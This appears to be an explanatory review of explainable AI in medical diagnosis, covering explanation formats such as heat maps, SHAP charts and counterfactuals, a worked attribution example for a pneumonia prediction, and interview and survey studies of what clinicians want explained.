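# Explaining AI diagnoses to patients and clinicians: which explanations people ask for and whether they help

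## What an AI diagnosis is and the ways it can be explained

An AI diagnosis is the output of a computer model that takes information about a patient, such as an X-ray, blood results or a written history, and returns the name of a disease or an estimate of its likelihood. Developers build most of these models by machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the known diagnoses of thousands of past cases as closely as possible. No one writes down the resulting rules. A deep neural network, the usual choice for medical images, can have millions of these numbers, and a doctor cannot learn from reading them why the model diagnosed pneumonia from one patient's scan.

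Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to supply reasons for a model's output. Clinicians want these reasons because they have to decide whether to act on the output, often with information that the model lacks. Patients have to live with the decision, and most have neither medical training nor experience with machine learning. Most work in the field is on local explanations, which explain a single prediction. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of an individual patient's diagnosis. A global explanation describes the whole model, including its training data, its error rates and the factors that most affect its predictions across all patients.

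### One prediction in eight formats

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman has a cough, and an AI system reads her chest X-ray together with a short clinical record. The most notable findings in the record are a fever and a raised level of C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood marker of inflammation. The system estimates her risk of pneumonia at 0.60, above the 0.50 threshold the hospital has set for an alert. An explanation format is a way of presenting the reasons for that estimate to the reader.

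| Format | What the screen might show for this patient |
|---|---|
| Confidence score | "Pneumonia: 60%" |
| Heat map | Her X-ray with a red patch over the lower right lung |
| Bounding box | Her X-ray with a rectangle around the same area |
| Feature attribution chart | Two bars: fever +0.20, raised CRP +0.30 |
| Similar cases | Five past patients with comparable X-rays and records, four with pneumonia and one with heart failure |
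| Counterfactual | "With a normal CRP the risk would be 0.20, below the alert level" |
| Text rationale | "Shadowing in the right lower lung, with fever and raised CRP, suggests pneumonia" |
| Facts about the model | "Training data: 90,000 X-rays from three hospitals. Misses 12 of every 100 pneumonias" |

A confidence score takes almost no extra work to provide, because a classifier's last step already turns its raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1. The screen displays the number for the predicted disease. This number doesn't show why the classifier predicted that disease, but *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, counts it as a form of explanation and describes it as a rating of how likely the output is to be correct. It can safely be read that way only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes and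 found, for example, that about 60 of every 100 patients with a pneumonia score of 0.60 have pneumonia.

A heat map is a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. One common way of making it comes from *Grad-CAM* (2016). An image network processes the picture in many layers, some of which are convolutional, meaning they scan for visual patterns. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, each recording where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how much the pneumonia score would change with the values in each grid, weights the grids accordingly, and adds them together. The grids are much coarser than the X-ray, so the enlarged heat map shows a patch with blurred edges.

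A bounding box shows where a finding lies and looks more like a mark that a radiologist would make. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) describes one system whose developers took the locations from written radiology reports. The box can come from a separate part of the system, so it may not match whatever influenced the risk estimate.

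Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it changed the prediction. SHAP, the best-known method, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the effect of each. LIME, an alternative, fits a simple additive formula to the model's behaviour on inputs close to the patient's. Cálem, Moreira and Jorge (2024), in *Intelligent systems in healthcare*, surveyed 42 explanation interfaces applicable to medical diagnosis and found that attribution was the most common content, usually shown as a bar chart.

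To find similar cases, a system represents each patient as a list of numbers and looks up the past patients whose lists are most similar. Some of the interfaces that Cálem and colleagues surveyed show all patients as dots on a two-dimensional map, coloured by diagnosis, and let the clinician click on nearby dots. Cálem and colleagues recommend including patients with other diagnoses. Showing only pneumonia cases, for example, would make a prediction of pneumonia look better supported than it is.

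A counterfactual describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different result. An algorithm searches for a small change that moves the patient's estimate across the threshold, and the interface presents it as a sentence, a list of differences or a pair of bars. The counterfactual describes how the model would respond, not how the disease would. For example, a drug that lowered this woman's CRP would lower the estimate without affecting any pneumonia she had.

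Text rationales come from several kinds of system. In *XMorph* (2026), a system for analysing brain tumours, one program makes the diagnosis and another writes the explanation. The system selects the features with the largest SHAP values and sends them, with the predicted class and the confidence, to GPT-5, a large language model (LLM, an AI system trained to produce text), which writes a clinical-style paragraph. Other systems learn from archives of radiology reports and write a new report directly from the image. An LLM that has made a diagnosis can also give reasons when asked. A chatbot also lets the user ask follow-up questions.

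Facts about the model as a whole come from records of its training data and from testing it on patients whose diagnoses the developers already know. The usual starting point is a confusion matrix, a table of right and wrong answers for each disease. Cálem and colleagues cite a study by Prince and colleagues in which engineers learned more from such figures than medical experts did.

### An attribution worked by hand

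The two bars in the table can be calculated by hand. If the X-ray and the rest of the record stay fixed while the fever (finding A) and the raised CRP (finding B) vary, the model gives four estimates.

| Findings present | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| A only (fever) | 0.20 |
| B only (raised CRP) | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Together the findings raise the risk by 0.50, and the task is to divide that rise between them. SHAP takes its rule from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way of sharing a joint payoff among players. Start with neither finding and add them one after the other. If the fever comes first, it lifts the risk from 0.10 to 0.20 and earns 0.10, and the CRP then lifts it from 0.20 to 0.60 and earns 0.40. If the CRP comes first, it earns 0.20 and the fever earns 0.30. Averaging over the two orders gives:

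- Fever: (0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.20
- Raised CRP: (0.40 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.30

The credits add up to 0.50. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, makes this a requirement under the name of local accuracy: the starting value plus all the credits must equal the model's output, here 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.60. For any number of inputs *d* the rule is

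$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

where π runs through all the orders in which the inputs could arrive, P is the set of inputs that arrive before input *i*, and *v* is the model's output when only the inputs in brackets are present. The number of combinations doubles with every added input, so beyond about 20 inputs software usually samples some of the orders. Models built from decision trees allow an exact shortcut.

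Occlusion, another attribution method, starts with all of the patient's findings and removes one at a time. Removing only the fever lowers the risk from 0.60 to 0.30, so the fever gets a credit of 0.30. Removing only the raised CRP lowers it from 0.60 to 0.20, so the CRP gets 0.40. These credits add up to 0.70, which is more than the whole rise in risk.

Occlusion and SHAP give different values because the two findings together raise the model's estimate by more than the sum of their separate effects. Alone, the fever adds 0.10 and the CRP adds 0.20, which would bring a patient with both to 0.40, but the model's estimate is 0.60. Occlusion counts the extra 0.20 in full for each finding, while SHAP gives half of it to each. Both methods describe the model correctly, but occlusion measures how far this patient's estimate would fall if a finding were absent, and SHAP measures a finding's share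 of the difference between the estimate and the starting point. A doctor who takes the SHAP bar of 0.30 as the drop to expect from a normal CRP will underestimate the drop, which is 0.40.

The starting point is a choice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a two-input model to show that changing the starting point can move credit from an even split to a single input without changing the model or the prediction. The same happens here on a ward where every patient has a fever. The natural comparison then starts at 0.20, so the fever gets no credit and the raised CRP gets all of the remaining 0.40.

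Computing SHAP values also requires a definition of an "absent" input. Few models accept a blank, so software has to fill the gap with a fixed value, an average over other patients, or an average over patients who match this one on the remaining inputs. When inputs tend to occur together, as fever and CRP do, the two averages give different SHAP values. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey also warn that most attribution methods measure association, so a tall bar for CRP is not evidence that CRP causes the disease.

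### Faithful, plausible and useful

Two correct methods can disagree, so researchers judge explanations with more specific terms than "correct". An explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the model's output, plausible if it sounds right to the reader, and useful if it improves the reader's understanding or decisions.

Suppose the pneumonia model relies on the word "PORTABLE" printed in the corner of an X-ray, because it has learned that X-rays from portable machines tend to come from sicker patients. A heat map highlighting that word would be faithful. It would look absurd to a radiologist, but it would be useful because it would give her a reason to distrust the prediction. A text rationale that described shadowing in the right lower lung would be plausible but unfaithful, and it would hide the model's fault.

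*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes one way such a rationale can arise. Developers train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to imitate those explanations, but its text may not match the reasoning of the model it accompanies. LLMs that explain their own answers have a similar weakness. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that LLM training favours convincing text, and that a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking it may give the wrong treatment. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats the measurement of faithfulness as unsolved, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the indirect tests give different results on different tasks.

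The bounding box shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. If a separate detector draws it, it may not reflect why the classifier gave 0.60, yet it may still direct a tired doctor to the right part of the lung. A faithful explanation can also fail to help its reader, as an experiment outside medicine shows. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would sort line graphs into two classes, with the help of highlighted regions. The researchers had built the AI's rule, so they could set how much of the highlighting was correct: 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants had 20 practice rounds with feedback and then 20 rounds without. They were less accurate at 70% and 55% than with perfect highlighting, but even perfect highlighting brought only some of them well above chance. They had no prior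 knowledge to use in the task, so the result may not apply to a radiologist examining a lung.

The vocabulary varies between authors. Lago and colleagues use "plausibility" for agreement with an expert's annotation, such as the overlap between a heat map and the outline of a tumour. Software can calculate that overlap without a reader's opinion. The map that exposed the word "PORTABLE" would score close to zero on this measure.

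### Understanding, trust and reliance

An explanation's usefulness depends on how it affects people, and studies measure that in ways that can give conflicting results. Self-reported understanding is a person's rating of how well they understood, while tested understanding is their score on questions with right answers, such as what the model would predict for another patient. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, self-ratings correlated with test scores only among participants who saw fully correct explanations. Different tests can also disagree, since some people predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used.

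Trust and reliance also need to be distinguished. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) treats trust as an attitude, which researchers measure with a questionnaire, and reliance as a behaviour, which they have to observe. A common behavioural measure is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the AI's estimate that a person moves after seeing it. If a doctor first puts the woman's risk at 0.30, sees the AI's estimate of 0.60 and settles on 0.45, she has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5 regardless of how much she later says she trusts the AI. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) notes discrepancies between the two kinds of measure in several of the studies it covers.

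Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong, so more reliance is not necessarily better. Researchers can tell the two apart only if their experiment includes cases where the AI is wrong, as experiments on physicians' diagnoses often do.

### The studies so far

To compare studies that use different explanations, it helps to know at which point the explanations differ. Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, divide an explanation into four layers, which they call elements:

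- Generation is the process that identifies and selects the causes. For the woman with the cough, it is the SHAP calculation on her record.
- Abstraction is the content that comes out: fever 0.20, raised CRP 0.30.
- Format is the design in which that content appears, here a bar chart. The word is narrower in this scheme than in general use, since a chart and a sentence can carry the same abstraction.
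- Communication is the reader's interaction with the explanation, such as hovering over a bar to see the normal range for CRP.

The division helps identify where an explanation fails. If the woman reads the bars correctly but has never heard of CRP, a better chart will not help her.

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, applied the layers to 82 user studies. They searched five databases in May 2024 and kept peer-reviewed work in which people assessed explanations from a real AI system. Feature importance, the review's term for attribution content including heat maps, appeared in 58 of the studies and was the only content in 36. Similar cases and other examples appeared in 14 and counterfactuals in 8. SHAP was the most common method, used in 17 studies, followed by Grad-CAM in 7. Sixty-nine studies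 used only local explanations, and 13 included global ones. Ten studies used only text, and because of the search date, the review provides little evidence about rationales from recent LLMs.

The participants were mostly clinicians or medical students, and people with formal medical knowledge took part in 75 of the 82 studies. Eight studies drew on participants' personal experience of illness, and only three tested how people with the condition in question dealt with the explanations. Some of this imbalance arose because the reviewers excluded 18 studies whose participants had no relevant knowledge, such as lay volunteers judging breast cancer predictions. But studies of patients were eligible, so there were few of them because researchers had rarely chosen to study patients. The samples were also small, averaging 34.5 participants. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer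 participants, which Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider too few for meaningful conclusions.

The studies also relied more on self-report than on testing. Of the 33 that assessed understanding, 17 used only participants' own ratings, and two used questionnaires to test what people had understood. About 30 studies measured trust. Two measured reliance, but that count depends on a narrow definition of reliance as willingness to hand control of a decision to the machine. Six studies recorded changes of mind after participants saw the AI's output, which the reviewers classed separately as "explanation power". Twenty-three studies, including three of those six, compared participants' answers with the correct ones.

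## Interviews with clinicians about what they want explained

In an interview study, researchers talk to a small number of clinicians, usually for 20 minutes to an hour, and sort the transcripts into themes. Participants can ask for things the researchers didn't think to offer, which a questionnaire with fixed options rarely allows. For *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019), an early example, researchers interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists asked about much more than the reasons for a single prediction. They wanted to know at the outset what the network was good and bad at, what its designers had optimised it for, and what its "subjective point-of-view" was, such as whether it tended to be cautious in its diagnoses. They compared this to what they know about a colleague when they ask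 for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to call borderline samples cancer can allow for it, and could do the same with a network.

These are requests for global information. Six interview studies published between 2024 and 2026 asked clinicians in other fields what they wanted to know.

### Six later studies

*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. All the radiologists used such software daily and had four years' experience with it, more than participants in the other interview studies had with the AI they discussed. The interviewers showed no screenshots, so participants may have had quite different systems in mind.

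Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong sorted 266 quotations into three themes: 72 on transparency and trust, 83 on the user interface, and 111 on users' knowledge, experience and attitudes. The largest subgroup, with 54 quotations, concerned what users need to know to judge the AI's output. The counts combine radiologists with AI experts, and one participant can contribute many quotations, so they measure how much participants discussed a topic rather than how many radiologists wanted something. The interview questions also mentioned heat maps and confidence information, so remarks about them were not always spontaneous.

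*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses working in intensive care in Australia, none of whom had used AI-driven decision support. They looked at two patient scenarios on a prototype of a system that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead.

In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians from fields including general practice, oncology, radiology and surgery. They used a toy example rather than a particular system to present three kinds of explanation: a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual and a short list of weighted rules. The rules were themselves the model, so a reader could trace every prediction back through them.

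Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, spoke to 20 professionals in the English West Midlands who treat patients with several long-term conditions. Thirteen were general practitioners or trainees, and the rest were nurses, pharmacists and geriatricians. Eighteen of the 20 had little or no experience of AI in health care. Most discussed "Janet", a hypothetical patient with physical illnesses and newly diagnosed depression. They described how they would choose an antidepressant for her, then imagined having an AI tool that presented the best options. The study therefore concerns treatment more than diagnosis.

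In the Netherlands, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) asked eight hospital clinicians and eight AI experts what background information should come with a model. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports their comments on three existing forms of documentation. The Model Card is a one- or two-page record that Google devised, mainly for developers. Model Facts is a summary for clinicians, styled like the fact boxes that come with some medicines. TRIPOD-AI is a reporting checklist for journal articles.

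The sixth study, *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025), reports interviews with 23 UK doctors about electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. ECG machines have printed automatic interpretations for decades, and several of the doctors had learned in training to ignore them. The interviewers showed the doctors a possible successor that colours the trace to mark a prolonged QT interval, a warning sign for dangerous heart rhythms.

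### The questions behind the requests

Clinicians often ask for a specific format, such as a heat map, when they have a question that several formats could answer. The requests in these studies fall under six questions.

| Question | What clinicians asked for | Kind of information | Where it came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this patient? | The location and type of each finding, trends in vital signs, reasons for unfamiliar advice | Local | Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong; Rahman and colleagues; Cooper and colleagues |
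| How sure is it? | A confidence score or interval for the prediction | Local | Rahman and colleagues; Röber and colleagues; Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong |
| What data did the developers train it on? | The origin and number of the patients, and who was left out | Global | Röber and colleagues; Mingels and colleagues |
| Where does it fail? | Error rates, weak spots, warnings against misuse | Global | Cai and colleagues; Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong; Mingels and colleagues |
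| What should I do next? | A likely cause, tests to order, urgent findings first | Local | Rahman and colleagues; Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong |
| How do I tell the patient? | Diagrams comparing the options and their risks | Mostly local | Cooper and colleagues |

The Thai radiologists valued heat maps because they could see where the software had found something, but one also wanted a label on each coloured area when an X-ray contains several findings. They also suggested that the software should distinguish a calcified nodule from a soft-tissue mass. In intensive care, ten of the 14 clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed preferred information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate or blood pressure, to routine figures. A senior nurse saw little value in length of stay as a reason, because staff already know that long stays bring complications. If the model did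 rely on length of stay, a faithful explanation would have to include it, even though the nurse would learn nothing from it.

Six of the 14 clinicians said their need for an explanation depended on how complex the patient or the decision was. One nurse contrasted assigning a bed, which needs little explanation, with diagnosing a pneumonia that could be mistaken for chronic lung disease. In the study by Cooper and colleagues, nine of the 20 participants said they would have more confidence in a recommendation if it came with a rationale, especially if the recommendation was unfamiliar. Clinicians also have to answer for their decisions. An interviewee in *Clinicians' Voice* said that a doctor can trust a device and still be uneasy about taking responsibility for a conclusion that was "not your own thought". Two of Cooper and colleagues' participants thought a recorded rationale could help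 justify a decision later, while three worried about their legal position if they went against the tool.

Clinicians in most of the studies wanted to know how certain the AI was. A doctor in intensive care asked for "shades of confidence" and suggested confidence intervals. But a single number can mislead when it appears beside another explanation. One of the Thai AI experts warned that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the heat map is in the right place. The radiologists also wanted to know how the software calculated the score, which is a question about how the software works in general, even though each score applies to a single case.

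In five of the 11 interviews by Röber and colleagues, clinicians brought up training data without being asked. They wanted to know which data the developers had used for training and testing, how large the sample was and how the model had been validated. Clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues wanted this information so that they could compare their own patient with the patients in the training data. One asked whether a model developed only on cancers at stage N1, with limited spread to nearby lymph nodes, would also suit a patient at stage N2. Another wanted a reminder of exclusions, such as pregnancy or a body mass index over 30, because doctors lose sight of them in daily practice. Clinicians need this global information for a local judgement about whether the model applies to their patient. An interface could make the comparison for them, and some participants suggested an interactive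 display that would do this.

Clinicians wanted more specific information about failures than developers usually give. The area under the curve (AUC), a common summary of performance, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A clinician in the Dutch study said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is still not good if its balance of missed cases and false alarms is wrong for the question at hand. In *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* (2025), another interview study, a clinician asked about the threshold for a classification: "Why is the cutoff 15 and not 20?" The Thai radiologists had worked out many of their software's weaknesses themselves. They knew that it repeatedly mistook nipple shadows and ECG leads for disease, and they wanted a quick way to report such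 errors.

Participants disagreed about how to handle a model's known limits. Some AI experts in the study by Mingels and colleagues proposed that software should refuse to make predictions for patients outside the model's intended range. One clinician objected that some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests and that the doctor should decide. Clinicians also disagreed about pop-up warnings, because busy staff may dismiss them without reading them.

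An attribution chart does not show a clinician what to do next. A junior nurse in Australia wanted the alert to name sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, up front instead of just reporting a raised temperature or heart rate. Radiologists in Thailand wanted urgent findings, such as a collapsed lung, listed first. To meet these requests, the system would have to draw a further conclusion, which could itself be wrong and need an explanation.

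Eleven of the 20 professionals in the study by Cooper and colleagues wanted output that patients could understand, so that doctor and patient could compare treatments together. Their suggestions included colours, diagrams and smiley faces to show the risks of each antidepressant. A trainee wondered whether a full comparison would overwhelm Janet, and a doctor in the ECG study said that explanations make most patients more anxious. These are clinicians' guesses, and what patients themselves ask for can differ.

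Whether global information matters as much to clinicians in general as it did to the pathologists in 2019 depends partly on what is counted as global. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies of what users want explained. Local explanations were important in 12 of them and global ones in six, and only three mentioned data sources. But the review counted data sources and measures of accuracy separately from "global explainability". If all three categories count as global information, the number rises from six studies to 10.

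Like the pathologists, clinicians in the later interviews wanted to know a system's strengths and limits. Their interest in training data was more mixed. Dutch clinicians asked for details about it, but in Thailand mainly the AI experts wanted to provide them, while the radiologists asked how accurate the software was and which findings it handled badly.

### When two explanations disagree

A clinician who notices that two attribution methods disagree might lose trust in the system. Rahman and colleagues explored this with their two scenarios, each about a different patient. In both, the prototype had issued a correct alert, and the screen showed each method's top three factors behind it. For the first patient, Method 1 ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm first, while Method 2 left it out of the top three. For the second patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but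 ranked it differently.

The participants were mostly untroubled, as long as the alerts were accurate. Staff go to the bedside after an alert, and 12 of the 14 described the explanation as a prompt to review the patient in light of everything else they knew. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor, because staff have to find out what is wrong anyway. A senior doctor compared this to ordinary medicine, where different evidence can lead to the same conclusion.

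The same doctor also said that a factor without context could be enough to make a clinician less certain. Twelve participants linked trust to agreement with their own thinking, and one doctor preferred Method 2 because it fitted "my ground truth". That preference reflects how plausible the doctor found the explanation, but it cannot establish which method described the model faithfully, and a clinician at the bedside has no way to check.

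The evidence for this finding is limited. Only three participants said explicitly that differing explanations can lead to the same decision, and six said that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, though others may have agreed without saying so. More importantly, every alert in the scenarios was correct. An explanation would be most valuable if it helped a nurse recognise a false alert, and the scenarios could not show whether disagreement between methods would help or hinder her in doing so. Disagreement can also matter more in diagnosis. Two explanations of a deterioration alert may both lead to the same bedside check, but if one explanation of a chest X-ray points to infection and another to heart failure, the doctor may have to choose between treatments.

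Doctors in the ECG study also put accuracy first. Most had no strong wish to understand how a highly accurate algorithm reached its result, and one emergency doctor said, "I actually want to know less", because of the pressure of work. But Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues defined explainability as being able to understand every step from input to output, which is far more than a heat map provides. The doctors liked the coloured ECGs, which let them see what the algorithm had picked out. One said that highlighting part of the trace "automatically adds weight" to the system's conclusion. That could be a problem if the conclusion is wrong.

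Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations become less important as users gain experience with a tool, but this is a prediction, because their participants had no such experience. After four years of daily use, the Thai radiologists still talked about heat maps and confidence scores, and some wanted fuller reasons. They had learned where the software tends to fail, but they still could not tell from experience why it had marked a particular spot on a new X-ray.

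### Importance scores that seemed too simple

Of the three kinds of explanation that Röber and colleagues presented, interviewees tended to prefer the feature importance scores. They could read the bar chart at a glance, and one said that a reader would not need to be a professional to understand it. Two of the 10 who discussed the formats said they already knew this one and might be biased towards it.

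Some of the same clinicians also doubted it because it was so simple. One asked whether the decision was really that simple, and another found a simple chart almost "not believable" for a decision that depends on many factors. Their doubt is reasonable. The SHAP chart for the woman with the cough, for example, doesn't show the interaction between fever and CRP, and a doctor who suspected that something was missing couldn't tell from the chart what it was.

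Röber and colleagues see two opposite risks with simple charts. A clinician who already agrees with the prediction may accept the chart too readily, because it confirms what she expected and hides details that might have raised doubts. An experienced clinician may dismiss the chart, reasoning that a problem with such an easy answer wouldn't need AI. An explanation that is easy to understand is therefore not necessarily plausible.

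The alternatives, rules and counterfactuals, also had problems. One interviewee found rules more believable because they showed how the model reached its decision, but two others thought a long list of them would be too complicated to use on the spot. Counterfactuals gave more insight but took longer to understand. One objection was that a counterfactual describes a different patient, one of endless others it could have described. Another was that a change in the model's prediction doesn't necessarily mean a change in the patient's health.

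The evidence for the "not believable" reaction is a couple of remarks in 30-minute interviews. They point to a possible reaction that designers had overlooked, but they don't show how common it is. The chart may also have been simple partly because it used a toy example, and a chart for a real patient could have many more bars.

### What clinicians can and cannot report

Interviews are good at uncovering things like this. A rating of four out of five for a bar chart would not have revealed that the chart seemed suspiciously easy, and a list of formats might never have included a comparison between the patient and the training data. Interviews also show what conditions clinicians attach to their requests. Seven of the 14 intensive-care clinicians wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional, and several Thai radiologists wanted to read the X-ray themselves before switching on the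 heat map, so an interface that showed everything they asked for at once would not meet these conditions.

Requests are less reliable when participants have to imagine the tool. Many people in these studies had never used a similar one, and Mingels and colleagues suspect that limited knowledge of AI kept some clinicians from fully expressing what they needed. *Clinicians don't know what explanations they need* (Sporsem, Finserås and Strümke, 2025) follows a team at a Norwegian hospital that was developing software to predict the risk of cerebral palsy in infants. Before they had used the system, clinicians struggled to say what explanations they needed, so the team started with minimal explanations and refined them based on the clinicians' reactions.

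Recruitment may also bias the findings. Röber and colleagues note that people who are interested in explainable AI or have strong opinions about it are more likely to accept an invitation to discuss it. The Thai study accepted only radiologists with at least three years' experience of the software, which excluded newcomers and anyone who had refused to use it.

None of the six studies measured whether participants understood the explanations correctly or made better decisions with them, so even an experienced clinician's request is not evidence that an explanation would improve a diagnosis. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong cite a usability test of another chest X-ray tool that had both features their own radiologists considered essential, heat maps and confidence values. Radiologists in the test were unsure how to interpret the confidence values. They took 14 seconds (33%) longer per report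 with the AI, though the increase was not statistically significant, and they spent much of the extra time looking at the heat maps.

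## Surveys in which clinicians compare explanation formats

In a comparison survey, researchers show each participant several explanation formats, whereas a clinician who asks for a heat map in an interview may never have seen the same diagnosis explained another way. Participants rate each format, usually on a Likert scale, which runs from strong disagreement to strong agreement with a statement about the explanation. Researchers usually choose the formats, but clinicians helped design those for one system that estimates the risk of psychosis. Several surveys concern AI systems that predict something other than a diagnosis, such as whether a patient needs a hospital bed.

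### Eight formats for a chest X-ray

Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 people about AI diagnoses of chest X-rays. Most were physicians, but five were medical students, and 63% said they had no experience with AI-based diagnosis. Participants rated four single formats (a heat map, a bounding box, a written report and a chatbot conversation), the four combinations of one visual and one textual format, and an AI diagnosis with no explanation. They scored each from 1 to 5 on how understandable and complete it was, whether it would speed up diagnosis, and whether they could use it in practice.

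| Format | Understandable | Complete | Fast | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Bounding box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heat map | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |

The bounding box with a report scored highest on all four scales. The heat map scored lower than having no explanation on three of them, though Wagner and Schlippe report a statistically significant gap only for speed. They conclude that heat maps slow diagnosis, but they base this on participants' impressions and did not time them.

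Adding information sometimes lowered the scores. A report with a heat map scored 2.88 for use in practice, lower than the report alone, and a bounding box with a chatbot scored 2.64, lower than the box alone. Physicians may have favoured the box with the report because the box showed where the finding was and the report described it in a form they already knew.

The scores also depend on the examples. The single visual formats used images from one X-ray collection, while the report and the chatbot used another. Wagner and Schlippe made the favoured combination by adding a report to an image. Because content and format changed together, a participant who preferred the report may have been responding to its content.

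Participants also judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each format, and half of them trusted false diagnoses. Even with the bounding box and report, 32% of answers were false and 20% partly false, so fewer than half were fully correct. The heat map led to the most false answers, but with only two diagnoses per format, one difficult X-ray could have changed the order, so the figures can't be used to rank the formats by safety. They do show that physicians can find an explanation very easy to understand and still get the diagnosis wrong.

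### Clinicians who missed an explanation

In the same survey, 88% of participants agreed that an AI system should explain its diagnosis. In *Bridging the AI chasm in oncology*, Galiana-Bordera, Aquerreta-Escribano and colleagues (2026) asked a related question of 46 clinicians, mostly radiologists, who had just assessed real cancer cases on a test platform built by CHAIMELEON, a European cancer imaging project. The clinicians first assessed 20 past cases without AI and then, at least 30 days later, assessed cases with an AI prediction on the screen. An information icon beside the prediction led to details of the model's performance and logic.

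The platform covered five cancers. Only the breast cancer model, which identified the type of tumour, came close to naming a disease. The other models sorted prostate cancers into low and high risk, staged colon cancers, assessed rectal cancers for local invasion and predicted how long lung cancer patients would survive.

The questionnaire received 65 responses, and clinicians who assessed more than one cancer could answer it more than once. In 23% of responses, the clinician agreed that they did not miss additional explanations to gain trust in the AI's response. The clinicians in the other 77% did not necessarily want more explanations, because the scale had a neutral option and the statement's negative wording was confusing. In 41% of responses, the clinician felt able to explain the AI's findings clearly to patients.

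The kind of prediction also mattered, with clinicians agreeing that the AI was accurate and matched their own judgement in 62% of responses about breast cancer but only 25% of those about lung cancer survival. Galiana-Bordera and colleagues recommend adding heat maps, summaries of feature importance or similar cases, but their participants did not compare these formats. The low scores Wagner and Schlippe found for heat maps are a reason to test them first.

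### Charts, trees and highlighted words

Two surveys compared formats for explaining predictions made from patient records. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) studied a system in Pavia, Italy, that predicts whether a patient with COVID-19 needs to be in hospital. Ten clinicians, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases, each assessed ten past patients. For every patient, they saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree built around the patient's case, and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another.

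Clinicians rated SHAP highest, both for being understandable and for helping with the decision. Two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on each tree. But preferences varied by specialty. The infectious disease specialists chose SHAP for 72% of their cases, while the emergency physicians chose it for 44% and the tree for 36%. One emergency physician liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Even clinicians who rated the same patient's explanations often disagreed, and no pair reached 0.4 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

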